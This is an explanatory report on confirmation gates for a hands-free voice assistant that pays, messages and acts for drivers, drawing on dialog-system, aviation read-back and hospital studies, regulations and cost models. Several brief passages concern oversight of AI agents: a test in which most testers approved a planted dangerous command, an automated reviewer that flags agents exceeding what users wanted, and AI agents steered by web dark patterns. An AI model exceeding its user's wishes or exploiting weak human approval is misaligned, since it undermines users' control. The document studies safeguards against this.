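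In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt in each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to justify letting software approve most actions in place of the user, so it had an interest in finding that human review works poorly.

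The testers also had less to lose than real users, because a dangerous command in the test environment couldn't damage anything of theirs, and some may have realised this. Seeing more prompts may not have caused the decline either. Unless the researchers randomly chose when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start.

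Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't calculate d′, which measures how well they told harmful commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse all prompts, d′ would be about 0.8 overall, falling from 0.9 early in a session to 0.2 after 50 prompts. But if tired testers refused fewer commands of every kind, part of that decline would come from greater reluctance to refuse rather than a weaker ability to tell the two apart.

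A programmer can answer 50 approval prompts in an afternoon. A driver who hears three on the way to work would need more than three weeks of commuting to reach that number. The long gaps might let her attention recover between requests, or she might still come to approve them out of habit.

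## Confirmation: what a spoken yes establishes

A driver who has approved dozens of correct requests may say "yes" to the next one out of habit, and the assistant will pay Martin Klein just as it would after a careful answer. Her "yes" could mean that up to four things are true:

1. She heard the assistant say something that called for an answer.
2. She understood the request and could say who would get the money and how much.
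3. She checked it against what she had asked for.
4. She wants this payment to go ahead.

If she caught only the rising tone of "Shall I go ahead?", just the first is true. If she could repeat "Martin Klein, 480 euros" but didn't compare it with her order, the first two are true. The fourth is the easiest to get wrong because she does want an invoice paid. She means her "yes" for that invoice, but the assistant applies it to a payment she doesn't want. She could also check a request, find that it matches her order, and no longer want it because she has remembered that Marta overcharged her.

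A prompt "yes" from a driver is decent evidence that she heard the question, unless she was talking to a passenger. To show that she understood it, she would have to say something about its content. Her answer can show whether she checked a request only when the request is wrong, because careful and careless people both say "yes" to a correct one.

### Asking outright and asking in passing

An assistant can ask for approval in two ways. In *explicit confirmation*, it asks whether a detail is right, as in "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?" In *implicit confirmation*, it mentions the detail and carries on unless the user objects, as in "When do you want to travel to Amsterdam?" In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) studied both in two Dutch telephone systems that gave train times.

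The implicit question saves time if the system has heard correctly. If it hasn't, the caller has to correct a false assumption in the question while answering it, which people find difficult. The system asked one caller who wanted to go to Reuver what day they wanted to travel to Winsum, then what day they wanted to travel to Utrecht, and later whether the destination was Zutphen.

The driver's assistant could ask for confirmation implicitly by saying, "I'm paying Martin Klein 480 euros. What day should I move your meeting to?" If she answers "Thursday", she has let the payment through without saying "yes".

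*Requesting confirmation*, a design guide from the speech software maker Nuance, warns that users may not notice an error in an implicit confirmation, or may be unsure how to correct it. The guide recommends implicit confirmation only when the software's confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm, and asking outright before a payment or anything the software can't undo.

*A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling in a speech dialog system* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) found that users preferred one final confirmation when nothing went wrong, but explicit confirmation when there was an error. Users can't know in advance whether an error will occur. If an assistant is usually right, they will probably favour the single final confirmation.

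### How callers corrected older systems

Callers to the Dutch timetable systems often objected without saying "no". When an explicit question was right, 93% of replies contained "yes" or an equivalent. When it was wrong, only 57% contained "no" or an equivalent, and 37% contained neither, often because the caller just gave the correct detail. The other 6% contained a "yes", as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". After a wrong implicit question, only 15% of replies contained a "no", but they averaged seven words instead of three.

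These figures describe how people object but don't measure how often they do. Krahmer and colleagues excluded 44 of the 487 exchanges from this analysis, including those in which the caller had accepted a wrong detail.

RoomLine, an experimental telephone system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University, provides figures on how often people object. In the mid-2000s, researchers recorded 449 calls to it and compared the details it mentioned with what the callers had asked for. The system raised some details in explicit questions and some in deliberate implicit ones, and it mentioned others only because its next sentence happened to include them.

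| How RoomLine mentioned the detail | Wrong details | Corrected at once | Share of details wrong before the reply | Share wrong if the caller didn't correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly ("Did you say 10 a.m.?") | 279 | 90% | 19% | 2% |
| Implicitly ("Starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?") | 229 | 48% | 29% | 18% |
| Incidentally (mentioning the day and hours of the rooms it had found, then asking what size the caller wanted) | 457 | 30% | 14% | 11% |

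Callers almost never "corrected" a detail that was right, so general suspicion doesn't explain the high detection rate for explicit questions. They said "yes" to 94% of the explicit questions with correct details and about 1% of those with wrong details, so only about three in every thousand details that got a "yes" were wrong. These calls are the best evidence that a spoken "yes" can be an excellent safeguard.

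But the callers' questions were much easier than the driver's. Each explicit question was a few words long and usually contained one detail. The callers' task was to book a room, and presumably they weren't driving at the same time. RoomLine also got almost one explicit question in five wrong, so callers had good reason to listen. The driver's assistant puts several details into one question and is nearly always right.

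Asking outright may not account for the whole difference between 90% and 48%, either. RoomLine mostly asked explicitly when its confidence was low, so the two kinds of question didn't cover the same mistakes. Callers who didn't correct an error in an implicit confirmation also hadn't necessarily missed it. A caller who only needed a room at a certain time, for example, could ignore a wrongly recorded request for a whiteboard. Of the 118 errors callers let pass at first, they corrected 49 later, and nearly all of those 49 mattered to the booking. Of the 69 they never corrected, 14 mattered.

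Software can therefore go wrong by treating the lack of an objection as agreement. After an implicit confirmation, RoomLine raised its confidence in a detail to 95% unless it detected a "no" or a new value. But in the table, only about 82% of the details that callers left uncorrected were right. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, developed a method that learned from data how much a reply should change the system's confidence. It clearly outperformed the fixed rules that most systems used then.

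Software can detect an objection that a caller expresses indirectly. Krahmer and colleagues trained a program to judge from a caller's reply whether the system's question had contained an error. It was right 97% of the time on data they had labelled by hand, compared with 68% for always guessing that there was no error. But the researchers counted an error as no error if the caller had explicitly accepted it.

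Tone of voice has the same limitation. In a companion study, the same researchers found that after a system's mistake, callers often paused longer before replying and spoke at a higher pitch. Listeners could tell from the sound alone whether there had been a problem, so an assistant could usefully ask again after a hesitant "yes". But these callers sounded different because they had noticed the mistake, and a driver who hasn't noticed "Martin" has no reason to hesitate.

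### Read-back in air traffic control

Pilots and air traffic controllers, who also depend on speech, confirm messages by *read-back* rather than with a "yes". The receiver repeats the content of the message so that the sender can catch mistakes.

1. The controller addresses an aircraft by its call sign and gives an instruction, such as a new altitude.
2. The pilot repeats the instruction and gives the call sign.
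3. The controller compares the repetition with the instruction.
4. If they differ, the controller corrects the pilot, who should then read back the correction.

AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* gives the example of a pilot who is supposed to fly a departure route called "HURCN TWO" but leaves out the "TWO" when reading it back. HURCN by itself is a single point on the map. If he flew what he read back, he would go straight there, skipping the route's other points and altitude restrictions. The controller has a duty to correct him, and if the mistake caused a conflict with another aircraft, investigators would blame the controller for not doing so.

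If the pilot had only answered "roger", which means he received the message, the controller would have had nothing to correct. Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, describes a pilot who answered "roger" to an instruction to change radio frequency and then had to call back to ask what the frequency was. In 48 hours of recordings from approach control, which handles aircraft near airports, pilots answered 15 times with just a click of the microphone, and six of those clicks were replies to instructions.

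### How often controllers catch a wrong read-back

Cardosi audited recordings from three parts of the US system. The first audit covered *en route* control, which handles aircraft between airports. Cardosi (1994), in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, covered take-offs and landings, and Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996), in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, covered approach control. Each used about 48 hours of tape from busy or moderately busy periods.

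| Type of control | Instructions and similar messages | Wrong read-backs | Wrong read-backs the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Tower | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Approach | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |

Wrong read-backs were rare, at well under 1% of messages, but controllers missed a third of them (42 of 127). In one case, a controller told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, the pilot read back 2,000, and the controller went on to a routine pressure setting without correcting the altitude. In another, the pilot got both a speed and a pressure setting wrong, and the controller corrected only the pressure setting, which came last.

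Controllers listen to read-backs all day and know that some will be wrong, but Cardosi doesn't think they can be expected to catch every error while doing their other work. A controller may already be thinking about the next instruction during a read-back, and people tend to hear what they expect to hear.

The type of detail seemed to matter too. In approach control, controllers missed 21% of wrong altitudes but 55% of wrong headings. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers may catch altitudes more easily because they keep assigning the same ones. If so, a driver who pays Marta every month may be quicker to notice a wrong name than one who is paying her for the first time. (There were only 14 wrong altitudes and 29 wrong headings, so the gap is uncertain.)

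The audits can't count misunderstandings that never became audible. The table leaves out pilots who said "roger" to an instruction they misheard and pilots who read back an instruction correctly but then did something else, though Cardosi and colleagues did notice one who read back the correct frequency and then dialled in the wrong one. A correct read-back is good evidence that the pilot heard the instruction and fair evidence that he understood it, but it doesn't guarantee that he will carry it out correctly.

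Pilots have come to rely less on short answers. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that full read-backs in approach control rose from 60% of replies in the 1996 audit to more than 82% in 2004.

### Long instructions

En route messages with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the instructions in Cardosi's audit but accounted for 26% of the wrong read-backs. In approach control, the read-back error rate rose from 0.7% for one piece of information to 3.6% for five. It then fell for longer messages, perhaps because many of them were standard approach instructions that pilots expected. Message length made little difference in tower control.

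Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*, analysed 51 hours of en route recordings from 2006 and found wrong or swapped details in 4% of read-backs. That is several times Cardosi's rate, but they scored messages differently from Cardosi, so the difference doesn't show that pilots had got worse. Errors increased once a message covered two or more topics, such as altitude and speed. They recommend limiting each message to three topics and always giving a route in a message of its own.

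Laboratory experiments suggest a similar limit. In *Comprehension of Navigation Directions* (Healy and Schneider, 2000), 48 students followed instructions such as "turn left two squares" by clicking on a grid. Each message contained one to six commands. Accuracy fell with every added command, most sharply between three and four. Doubling the number of words in each command made little difference overall, so the number of commands mattered more than their length.

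In *Effects of Instruction Modality and Readback on Accuracy in Following Navigation Commands* (Healy, Schneider and Barshi, 2004), half the students had to repeat the commands aloud before following them. This made them less accurate when they had heard four or more commands, apparently because speaking disturbed their memory of what came next. The general pattern was the same across three experiments. A driver who has to repeat a request with five details could therefore remember it less well than if she had kept quiet.

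But how people interpret a message can affect how accurately they repeat it. In a later experiment with a similar grid, students heard identical commands, but "up" and "down" meant moving within one layer for some and between layers for others. Students who had to picture moves between layers made mistakes in 38% of their repetitions, compared with 24% for the rest. A correct repetition is therefore some evidence of understanding, at least when the message is long enough to strain memory, but "Martin Klein" is short enough to repeat without thinking.

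### Read-back in hospitals

Hospitals borrowed read-backs from aviation. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) identify misunderstood telephone calls about critical results as an avoidable danger to patients and point to pilots' read-backs as the model.

The medical procedure adds a written record. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory reports that the body that accredits US hospitals asks anyone who takes an order or a test result by telephone to write it down or type it in, read it back, and get confirmation from the caller. The nurse then doesn't have to remember the message, and reading from the note also tests whether the note is right. AHRQ's *Tool*, a US health agency's guidance on the "check-back", likewise requires a spoken exchange in which the receiver acknowledges the message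 and the sender confirms that the receiver has understood it.

Two people can complete a read-back perfectly and still harm the patient. The Advisory describes a patient who got two doses of the antibiotic Zosyn before the pharmacy pointed out that it is a penicillin derivative and staff stopped the drug. The patient was unharmed. A nurse can write down "Zosyn", read it back and hear "correct" without either person considering whether this patient should have it. Read-back checks whether the listener understood the order, but somebody also has to compare the order with the patient's records to catch an unsuitable drug.

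### Who repeats and who checks

When the driver's assistant says, "I'll pay Martin Klein 480 euros. Shall I go ahead?", it is reading back her order, as a pilot reads back a controller's instruction. The read-back makes the assistant's mistake audible, as intended, but she still has to catch it, which trained controllers failed to do a third of the time.

The two procedures differ in her reply. The assistant's question may contain details she never mentioned, such as which account the money will come from, so she has to hear it correctly too. Her "yes", like a pilot's "roger" to a controller, acknowledges the message without showing what she heard. If she misheard the name as "Marta", neither she nor the assistant will discover the mistake.

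Suppose the assistant asked her to state the content instead. It could do this in two ways, and they would catch different mistakes.

| What the assistant asks | Her answer if she notices the error | Her answer if she doesn't | What the assistant learns if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll pay Martin Klein 480 euros. Shall I go ahead?" | "No, Marta" | "Yes" | Almost nothing |
| "I'll pay Martin Klein 480 euros. Who am I paying?" | "No, Marta" | "Martin Klein" or "Marta Klein" | Whether she heard the name correctly |
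| "Who should get the 480 euros?" | There is no error to notice yet | "Marta Klein" | That its choice of payee is wrong |

When a user repeats "Martin Klein" after the assistant, she shows only that she heard the name. If she misheard it as "Marta", her answer reveals the mistake. If the assistant doesn't offer a name, she has to supply it from her own knowledge. The software then compares her answer with the name it has, a check she might have skipped while distracted by traffic.

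This depends on the assistant hearing her correctly the second time. Krahmer and colleagues cite 1998 research in which a speech recogniser made errors 16% of the time after a correct recognition but 44% of the time after an incorrect one, probably because people start speaking unnaturally clearly when a machine has misunderstood them. Today's recognisers are much better, but one that misheard a name as "Martin" could easily do so again. The assistant would then take her answer as confirming its choice and pay the wrong man with more confidence than before.

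It also can't help if her own order was the mistake. Aviation researchers call a similar error a *type II hearback error*, in which the pilot correctly repeats a wrong instruction and the controller who gave it doesn't notice the mistake. If the driver said "Martin" by accident, hearing the assistant repeat it gives her another chance to notice. If the assistant only asks her for the name, she may correct herself or repeat the slip.

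### When the person asking wants a yes

A spoken "yes" is harder to rely on in telephone sales, because the person asking the question profits from it. Two sets of US rules are meant to make spoken agreement more reliable despite that incentive.

The Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule applies to payments by methods that lack the legal protections of ordinary credit and debit cards. A seller who relies on spoken authorisation for such a payment must have a recording that shows both that the customer agreed and that she was told what she was paying for, how much, on what dates and from which account. Another part of the rule covers sellers who already have a customer's account number and offer a free trial that turns into a paid service. They must record the whole call and have the customer give at least the last four digits of the account herself, which, unlike saying "yes",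 she can't do without listening.

The Federal Communications Commission's rules deal with *slamming*, which means switching someone's telephone company without permission. A company can prove that it had permission through *third-party verification*, in which somebody independent questions the customer and records the answers. The verifier can't belong to the company, work in the same place or gain financially from a "yes". If a salesperson connects the call to the verifier, the salesperson then has to drop off the line. Under the rules as the commission revised them in 2018, the verifier must establish, among other things:

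- who the customer is
- that the person on the line has the authority to make the change
- that this person wants to make it
- that this person understands it to be a change of company and not, for instance, an upgrade
- which telephone numbers and services it affects

The rules thus separate wanting a change from understanding it, so a "yes" to one question doesn't count as a "yes" to the other. They also reflect the fact that someone who earns money when a customer agrees is a poor judge of whether the customer has agreed.

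Some companies got around this by deceiving customers before the verifier joined the call. A salesperson might claim to be from the customer's existing telephone company, or tell her that the questions were a formality and to answer "yes" to all of them. The verifier then recorded clear answers from a customer who misunderstood what she was agreeing to. In 2018 the commission made a customer's permission invalid if the salesperson had misrepresented something important, even if the verification itself had followed the rules. It has also accused companies of submitting fabricated recordings.

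The assistant's claim that Martin Klein is "the contact for the invoice" can mislead the driver before she answers, as a dishonest salesperson's claim would, even though the assistant earns no commission on payments to him. Having a second program ask the question would help only if that program got the name from the driver or the invoice. If it took the name from the assistant's records, it would ask about Martin too.

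## Designing confirmation gates for hands-free use

A spoken "yes" shows little about how carefully the driver listened, so better protection has to come from changing the confirmation gate. The assistant can ask a question that is easier to check, require a more specific answer than "yes", or wait to ask until the driver has attention to spare. Its makers can also design it so that less depends on her answer.

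Each of the nine rules below takes one of these approaches. None of the studies described so far tested these rules on drivers approving an AI assistant's actions, so the evidence for them is indirect.

| Rule | Kind of support | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Put one detail in each sentence | Partly tested | Callers to RoomLine, an older telephone system, caught most errors in short questions |
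| Say the riskiest detail last | Reasoned | Limits of working memory |
| Ask for an answer with content in it | Borrowed | Air traffic control and telephone sales |
| Treat silence or an unclear reply as "no" | Partly tested | Details that RoomLine's callers left uncorrected were often wrong |
| Wait until the car has stopped | Reasoned | Experiments on listening while driving |
| Hold the action for a screen | Partly tested | People judging an assistant's answers with nothing else to do |
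| Leave time to undo the action | Reasoned | No direct test |
| Set limits on spending and contacts beforehand | Reasoned | No direct test |
| Have separate software check the action | Tested, but not on spoken orders | OpenAI's automated reviewer |

### What Gemini and Siri ask about now

When a driver dictates a text message on Android Auto, Google's system for running phone apps on a car's display, Gemini repeats the message and asks whether to send it, according to Google's *Send and receive messages*. The driver can then send, cancel or change it. The instructions include repeating the message but not the recipient's name, so an assistant that followed them exactly could read the message back correctly and still send it to the wrong person.

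Apple leaves more of the decision to the software. In an answer to developers, Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* describes two safeguards for risky actions, requiring the user's explicit confirmation and requiring her to unlock the device first. The system assesses risk as it runs to decide when to apply them, though developers can also set them for particular situations. According to Apple's *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, Siri may ask for confirmation on its own before an action with side effects, such as a deletion. Developers can also add their own confirmation question, and Apple's *requestConfirmation()* tells them to do so before any potentially destructive or unsafe work.

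These answers give developers a principle rather than a list of actions, so a driver can't be sure which commands will prompt a question. When the assistant doesn't ask, she may assume that nothing is at stake. Assessing risk also won't necessarily help with a misheard name, because a 480-euro payment to Martin looks about as risky as one to Marta.

### Wording the question

The 14-second request about Martin's payment put five details into one sentence and asked for approval at the end. If the assistant gave each detail its own short sentence, the driver would have a moment to compare it with what she wanted before hearing the next. RoomLine's callers caught most errors in questions that short, and pilots repeat short messages more accurately than long ones.

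However, splitting up a request makes it longer. If the assistant asked about each detail separately, one payment would take five answers, and the driver would soon be giving them out of habit. The assistant could instead leave out details taken from her standing settings, such as which account to use. But this would hide any error in those settings, so it works only for details that she chose herself and rarely changes.

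The order of the details matters too. "Shall I pay four hundred and eighty euros to Martin Klein?" takes 4.4 seconds at the same speaking rate. It opens as a question, so she knows from the start that she will have to decide something. The name comes last, so she can judge it as soon as she hears it instead of having to remember it for more than 12 seconds, as in the longer version.

No experiment described here compared different orders. In one of Cardosi's recordings, the controller corrected only the last of a pilot's two mistakes, but a single exchange is weak evidence. The best reason to adopt the rule before anyone has tested it is that it has almost no downside.

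Putting the most important detail at the end of a confirmation question could backfire if the assistant lets users interrupt. A driver who has heard many such questions may say "yes" at "Shall I pay four hundred and eighty euros" and cut off the detail the designer most wanted her to hear. The assistant should ignore a "yes" that starts before the last detail has ended, and ask again.

The software also has to identify the riskiest detail, which is usually the recipient for a message and the payee or the amount for a payment. Speech recognition can help if it keeps its second-best match. If "Martin" scored only slightly higher than "Marta", the assistant should put the name last or, better, ask "Marta or Martin?" The user can't answer that question with "yes", and the reply takes only one word. But the assistant won't ask if speech recognition wrongly gives "Martin" a high confidence score,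 and two similar names may be hard to tell apart over road noise.

### What should count as an answer

If the driver's answer to "Who should get the 480 euros?" doesn't match the name the assistant already has, the assistant should hold the payment rather than trust the later answer, because it can't tell which time it misheard her.

The assistant has to ask for a detail the user knows. Asking for the amount works well if she decided to send her nephew £50, but badly if the figure comes from an invoice she opened last week. She might remember that Marta is waiting to be paid, but not whether the invoice was for 480 euros or 460. The assistant would then have to either refuse a correct payment or tell her the figure and ask her to approve it, as in an ordinary confirmation.

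These questions also take more effort to answer than "Shall I go ahead?", and people will resent being asked them about small things. If the driver pays the same person every month, answering "Marta Klein" may become as automatic as saying "yes". These questions therefore work best for rare, high-stakes actions.

The assistant also needs a rule for silence and for replies it can't interpret. Suppose 100 payment requests get no clear answer, and two of them are wrong. If each wrong payment permanently loses the user £500, treating an unclear answer as "yes" costs £1,000. Treating it as "no" avoids that loss but delays 98 correct payments, which costs £98 if each delay costs £1. For songs, with the same error rate and delay cost, a wrong choice might cause 10p worth of annoyance, so "yes" costs 20p and "no" still costs £98. The assistant should therefore treat an unclear answer as "no" for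 payments, but it can reasonably play a song unless the user objects.

Counting silence as "no" is also risky, because the driver may have said "yes" just as a lorry went past and believe for the rest of the week that she has paid Marta. The assistant therefore needs to report later what it didn't do as well as what it did. It may also mistake a passenger's "yeah" for her approval. It could make this mistake less often by recognising her voice, but it would then sometimes reject her when she has a cold.

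### When to put off a decision

An assistant that can't get a careful answer from the user now may be able to get one later. Whether it should wait depends on how much harm a later check would prevent and how much harm the delay would cause.

Let e be the chance that a request is wrong and L the loss if the error goes through. The driver catches a share h of the errors when she hears the request and a share k when she reads it on a screen. Asking by voice then leaves an average loss of e × L × (1 − h) per request. Waiting for a screen leaves e × L × (1 − k), plus the cost of the delay, d. Waiting is the better choice when

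e × L × (k − h) > d

Suppose 2% of requests are wrong, the driver catches 20% of errors by voice and 60% on a screen, and waiting until she can look at a screen costs her £1. If a mistake would cost £500, waiting saves an average of 0.02 × (0.6 − 0.2) × £500 = £4, which exceeds the £1 cost, so the assistant should defer. If a mistake would cost £20, waiting saves only 16p, so it should ask by voice.

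The two choices break even at a loss of £125. The threshold moves a good deal if the assumptions change.

| What changes | Defer if a mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|
| Nothing | £125 |
| Only 0.2% of requests are wrong | £1,250 |
| The screen raises detection to 30%, not 60% | £500 |
| The delay costs £10 | £1,250 |
| The assistant is unsure of the name, and 20% of such requests are wrong | £12.50 |

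The detection rates are illustrative, because none of the experiments measured them for drivers. Geipel and Keysar's participants caught ten percentage points more of the trick questions when reading than when listening, and the same improvement here would put the threshold at £500. A driver who waits could improve by more, because she no longer has to deal with traffic or rely on voice.

The loss from a mistake is also harder to estimate than it looks. It has a dollar amount when the mistake is a payment, but not when a complaint about a manager goes to that manager. The harm from delay varies just as much. Directions and a message saying "I'm running ten minutes late" are useless once the driver has parked, so an assistant that deferred everything it was unsure about would fail at much of what drivers want from it.

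Sometimes the assistant shouldn't ask. A voice question saves e × L × h on average, which is £2 for the £500 payment and 8p for the £20 one. If she would rather lose 8p than be interrupted, the assistant would do better to make the small payment without asking and tell her afterwards.

### Waiting for the car or for a screen

Deferral combines asking later with asking on a screen, but designers could make these changes separately. An assistant could wait until the driver has stopped and then ask aloud, so she would no longer have to watch traffic but would still have to rely on speech. Or it could let her read the request when she reaches a screen.

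Waiting for the car to stop before asking for confirmation would help because drivers don't reliably choose a good moment themselves, as Horrey and Lesch found in their minivan study. Asking when the car is parked is much better than asking at a red light, because the driver may still be distracted when the light changes.

The requests could also pile up. A driver who arrives home with shopping to unload and six questions waiting may approve all six to be done with them. The assistant could reduce that risk by asking about the most consequential action first and not asking about trivial ones. The driver may also have forgotten what she ordered an hour earlier, especially if the request involves a figure rather than a name.

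A screen can help with forgetting because it can show the invoice beside the proposed payment, so the user doesn't have to check what she heard against what she remembers. For a short, simple request, reading instead of listening may not matter much by itself, since readers in González and colleagues' study did better than listeners only when the evidence was a whole paragraph.

People miss errors on screens as well. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI agents that operate websites for their users respond to 16 kinds of *dark pattern*, a design that steers people into choices against their own interests. One agent agreed to personalised advertising because it wrongly concluded that it had to in order to subscribe to a creator's channel. The study also had people watch an agent work, with the option to take over at any time. Their supervision helped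 it avoid more of the dark patterns, but some still worked. Supervising also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

These supervisors had to follow the agent through a website, which is harder than comparing two names. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that k is near 100%, and deferring a request to a screen full of other notifications could lower it further.

### What a car's display may show

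A driver might not need to wait if the car's display showed her only the name. She could read "Martin Klein" in one short glance, and the name would still be on the screen if a cyclist distracted her first. But Apple restricts what voice apps can put on a CarPlay screen.

Apple began allowing conversational voice apps such as ChatGPT in CarPlay in February 2026. Its developer guide requires these apps to work mainly by voice and instructs developers not to show text or images in response to questions, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.4 adds a new category of CarPlay apps* (2026). AppleInsider reports that the apps can have at most three levels of screens and that Apple must approve each one. An older version of the guide, summarised in Manuals.plus' *CarPlay App Programming Guide*, also bans apps from displaying the content of messages and emails.

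The ban on text has exceptions. In Apple's *Clarification and disambiguation in voice-only mode*, a developer asks whether an assistant that needs to clarify something must rely on speech alone, and an Apple engineer recommends showing an alert or a screen with text the developer has prepared for that stage of the conversation. Apple's *Rev up your CarPlay app* explains that the CarPlay voice screen in iOS 27 can also show a short prompt, an animated icon and up to two buttons, for instance to start navigation or place a call.

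A button marked "Pay" would be quicker than a spoken answer, and a passenger's "yeah" couldn't set it off. But a tap would be no better evidence that the driver had checked the recipient's name, unless the name appeared next to the button. Apple's answers leave it unclear whether a developer could show "Martin Klein, 480 euros" there, because the engineer's advice is about text written in advance. A reviewer at Android Authority complained that Gemini Live on Android Auto took up part of the display and showed only a blue animation.

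In *Entitlement review and monetization*, Apple also tells developers not to instruct people to pick up their iPhone while driving to get past a block on an action. If an app requires a driver to unlock her phone before a payment, and the phone is locked, the app must therefore hold the payment until she stops. Together, the two rules amount to a crude form of deferral, which applies whether she is sending £5 or £5,000.

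### Leaving less to the answer

The remaining three rules protect the driver even if she isn't listening. With an undo period, the assistant acts on her spoken "yes" but keeps the action reversible for a while, so she can check it later. If she never checks, a payment with an undo period still goes through, whereas a deferred payment doesn't.

The £500 example shows how much that difference matters. Its figures are based on the assumptions that an undo period costs nothing and that she catches 60% of the remaining errors whenever she reviews a payment.

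| Gate | Errors that get through | Average cost per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Voice question only | 80% | £8.00 |
| Wait for a screen | 40% | £5.00 (including £1 for the delay) |
| Voice question and undo period, always reviewed | 32% | £3.20 |
| Voice question and undo period, reviewed half the time | 56% | £5.60 |

An undo period beats deferral here only if she reviews more than five of every eight payments. The figures are also valid only if her two checks are independent. If she approved the payment because the assistant told her that Martin was the contact for the invoice, she may still believe that when she reviews the payment.

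The undo period has to outlast the journey, since an undo button that disappears after 30 seconds is useless to somebody who will be driving for an hour. If the driver is paying Marta, she has to wait that long for her money, or at least can't count on keeping it until then. Some actions can't be undone at all, such as sending a message that Martin has already read, so the assistant can only delay them.

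Limits on spending and contacts let the driver make the difficult decisions beforehand, at a desk and with her full attention. She might let the assistant pay up to £200 at a time to people she has paid before, with a weekly maximum so that small mistakes can't add up to a large loss. If she has never paid Martin, the software will stop the payment whether or not she notices his name.

If she once repaid Martin for a dinner, though, he will be on the list. Limits catch only errors that cross them. They also block some payments she wants, such as one to a new plumber, which gives her a reason to loosen them. One-time permissions also tend to be broad. When a driver pairs a phone with a car in CarPlay, Apple asks whether to share routes with the vehicle, and agreeing covers any navigation app she uses with that car. Sharing a route with one's own car is fairly harmless, but the same approach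 to payments would let a newly installed app spend her money.

A separate automatic check can catch more errors than a busy listener because it can examine each action. If a check on the driver's payments performed as well as OpenAI's reviewer did in its tests, it would stop 18 of the 20 wrong payments in 1,000 requests and hold up about nine correct ones. The busy listener caught four errors and refused 49 correct requests.

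That comparison makes the software look better than it is, because the reviewer was checking for agents that did more than their users wanted, not for misheard names. To catch a misheard name, it would need a source other than the assistant's own transcript, such as the original audio or an invoice, though a birthday present wouldn't have an invoice.

Developers can't yet assume that the phone will handle confirmation for them. In the forum post *Enhancement*, a developer asks Apple for a check that would run before every action and return one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or require confirmation. The developer wants it partly because spoken or typed commands are "noisy" and may lead an assistant to choose a destructive tool by mistake. The developer also proposes that the phone record each decision, which would help a user find out why a payment went through.

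### A careful question in heavy traffic

Confirmation gates that make the driver think harder will take attention from the road. To answer "Who should get the 480 euros?", she has to recall a name and say it aloud, which probably distracts her more than a quick "yes" does.

Long exchanges already annoy some drivers. A columnist at Android Authority describes having to name the contact, dictate the message and listen to it read back when sending a message with Gemini on Android Auto. The columnist calls the current system "a safety risk" and says Gemini often gets the dictation wrong. This is one person's experience, but each readback adds to the time the driver spends on the message, and an error means another round.

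An easy confirmation question lets a driver keep most of her attention on the road. If the traffic gets difficult, she can half listen and say "yes", which puts her money at risk but is safer for her and any cyclist nearby. A question that she can't answer without thinking removes that option unless she is willing to leave it unanswered. Making her think could therefore protect her money better but make her driving less safe.

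The deferral rule can take this into account. If s is the average cost of the extra crash risk from asking while she drives, the assistant should wait when

e × L × (k − h) + s > d

Suppose a demanding question at a busy junction adds a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that would cost £1 million. Then s is £1, and the assistant should defer even the £20 payment, since £1.16 is more than £1. On a quiet road s may be close to zero. The naturalistic studies found no higher crash risk when drivers talked, though they didn't test questions designed to be hard to answer without thinking.

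In a moving car, the assistant should ask few questions, keep them short, and accept "later" as an answer. It should save questions that need a substantive answer until the driver has parked. If it has access to the car's data, it could also stay silent while she is turning or braking, then repeat any interrupted question from the start. These suggestions are all extrapolated from experiments on other things, and a designer would have to test how they affect both her driving and her answers.

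American regulators give designers little help with this. Monk and colleagues recount that NHTSA planned guidelines on driver distraction in three phases. The first covered built-in screens and controls, the second was to cover phones and other portable devices, and the third was to cover voice interfaces. As of January 2026, the agency had published nothing for voice, so researchers apply its limits on glances to voice systems. A spoken question can meet those limits however hard it is to answer, since the driver doesn't have to look at anything.

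### People who cannot turn to a screen

Holding an action until the user reviews it on a screen works only if the user can read the screen. Many blind people can't, and neither can some people with low vision or little schooling. If the assistant holds every large payment until they read it, they will either be unable to use the assistant for anything important or have to ask someone else to approve their payments. If it drops the requirement for them, they get a weaker safeguard than everyone else.

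A screen lets users check one detail at a time, without hurry, and return to it. Audio can provide some of this. The assistant could store the request as separate items that a blind user steps through with her screen reader or reads on a braille display. It could also say the payee's name by itself and spell it out, which would distinguish "Martin" from "Marta" better than repeating the whole sentence.

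The deferral rule still works if k stands for her best available way of checking. Suppose she catches 20% of errors when she hears a request while cooking, and 45% when she goes through it item by item later. With the other figures as before, the threshold rises from £125 to £200, and the assistant should still defer the £500 payment. But going through items by ear may take her longer than reading takes a sighted person. If that doubles the cost of waiting to £2, the threshold rises to £400.

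Other confirmation rules can exclude people. A user whose speech the assistant often misunderstands may fail a gate that requires her to say a name, even if she knows it well. The assistant may mistake silence for a refusal when a user needs a long time to reply. Both users would benefit from another way to answer, such as a physical button, and from an assistant that doesn't discard unanswered requests.

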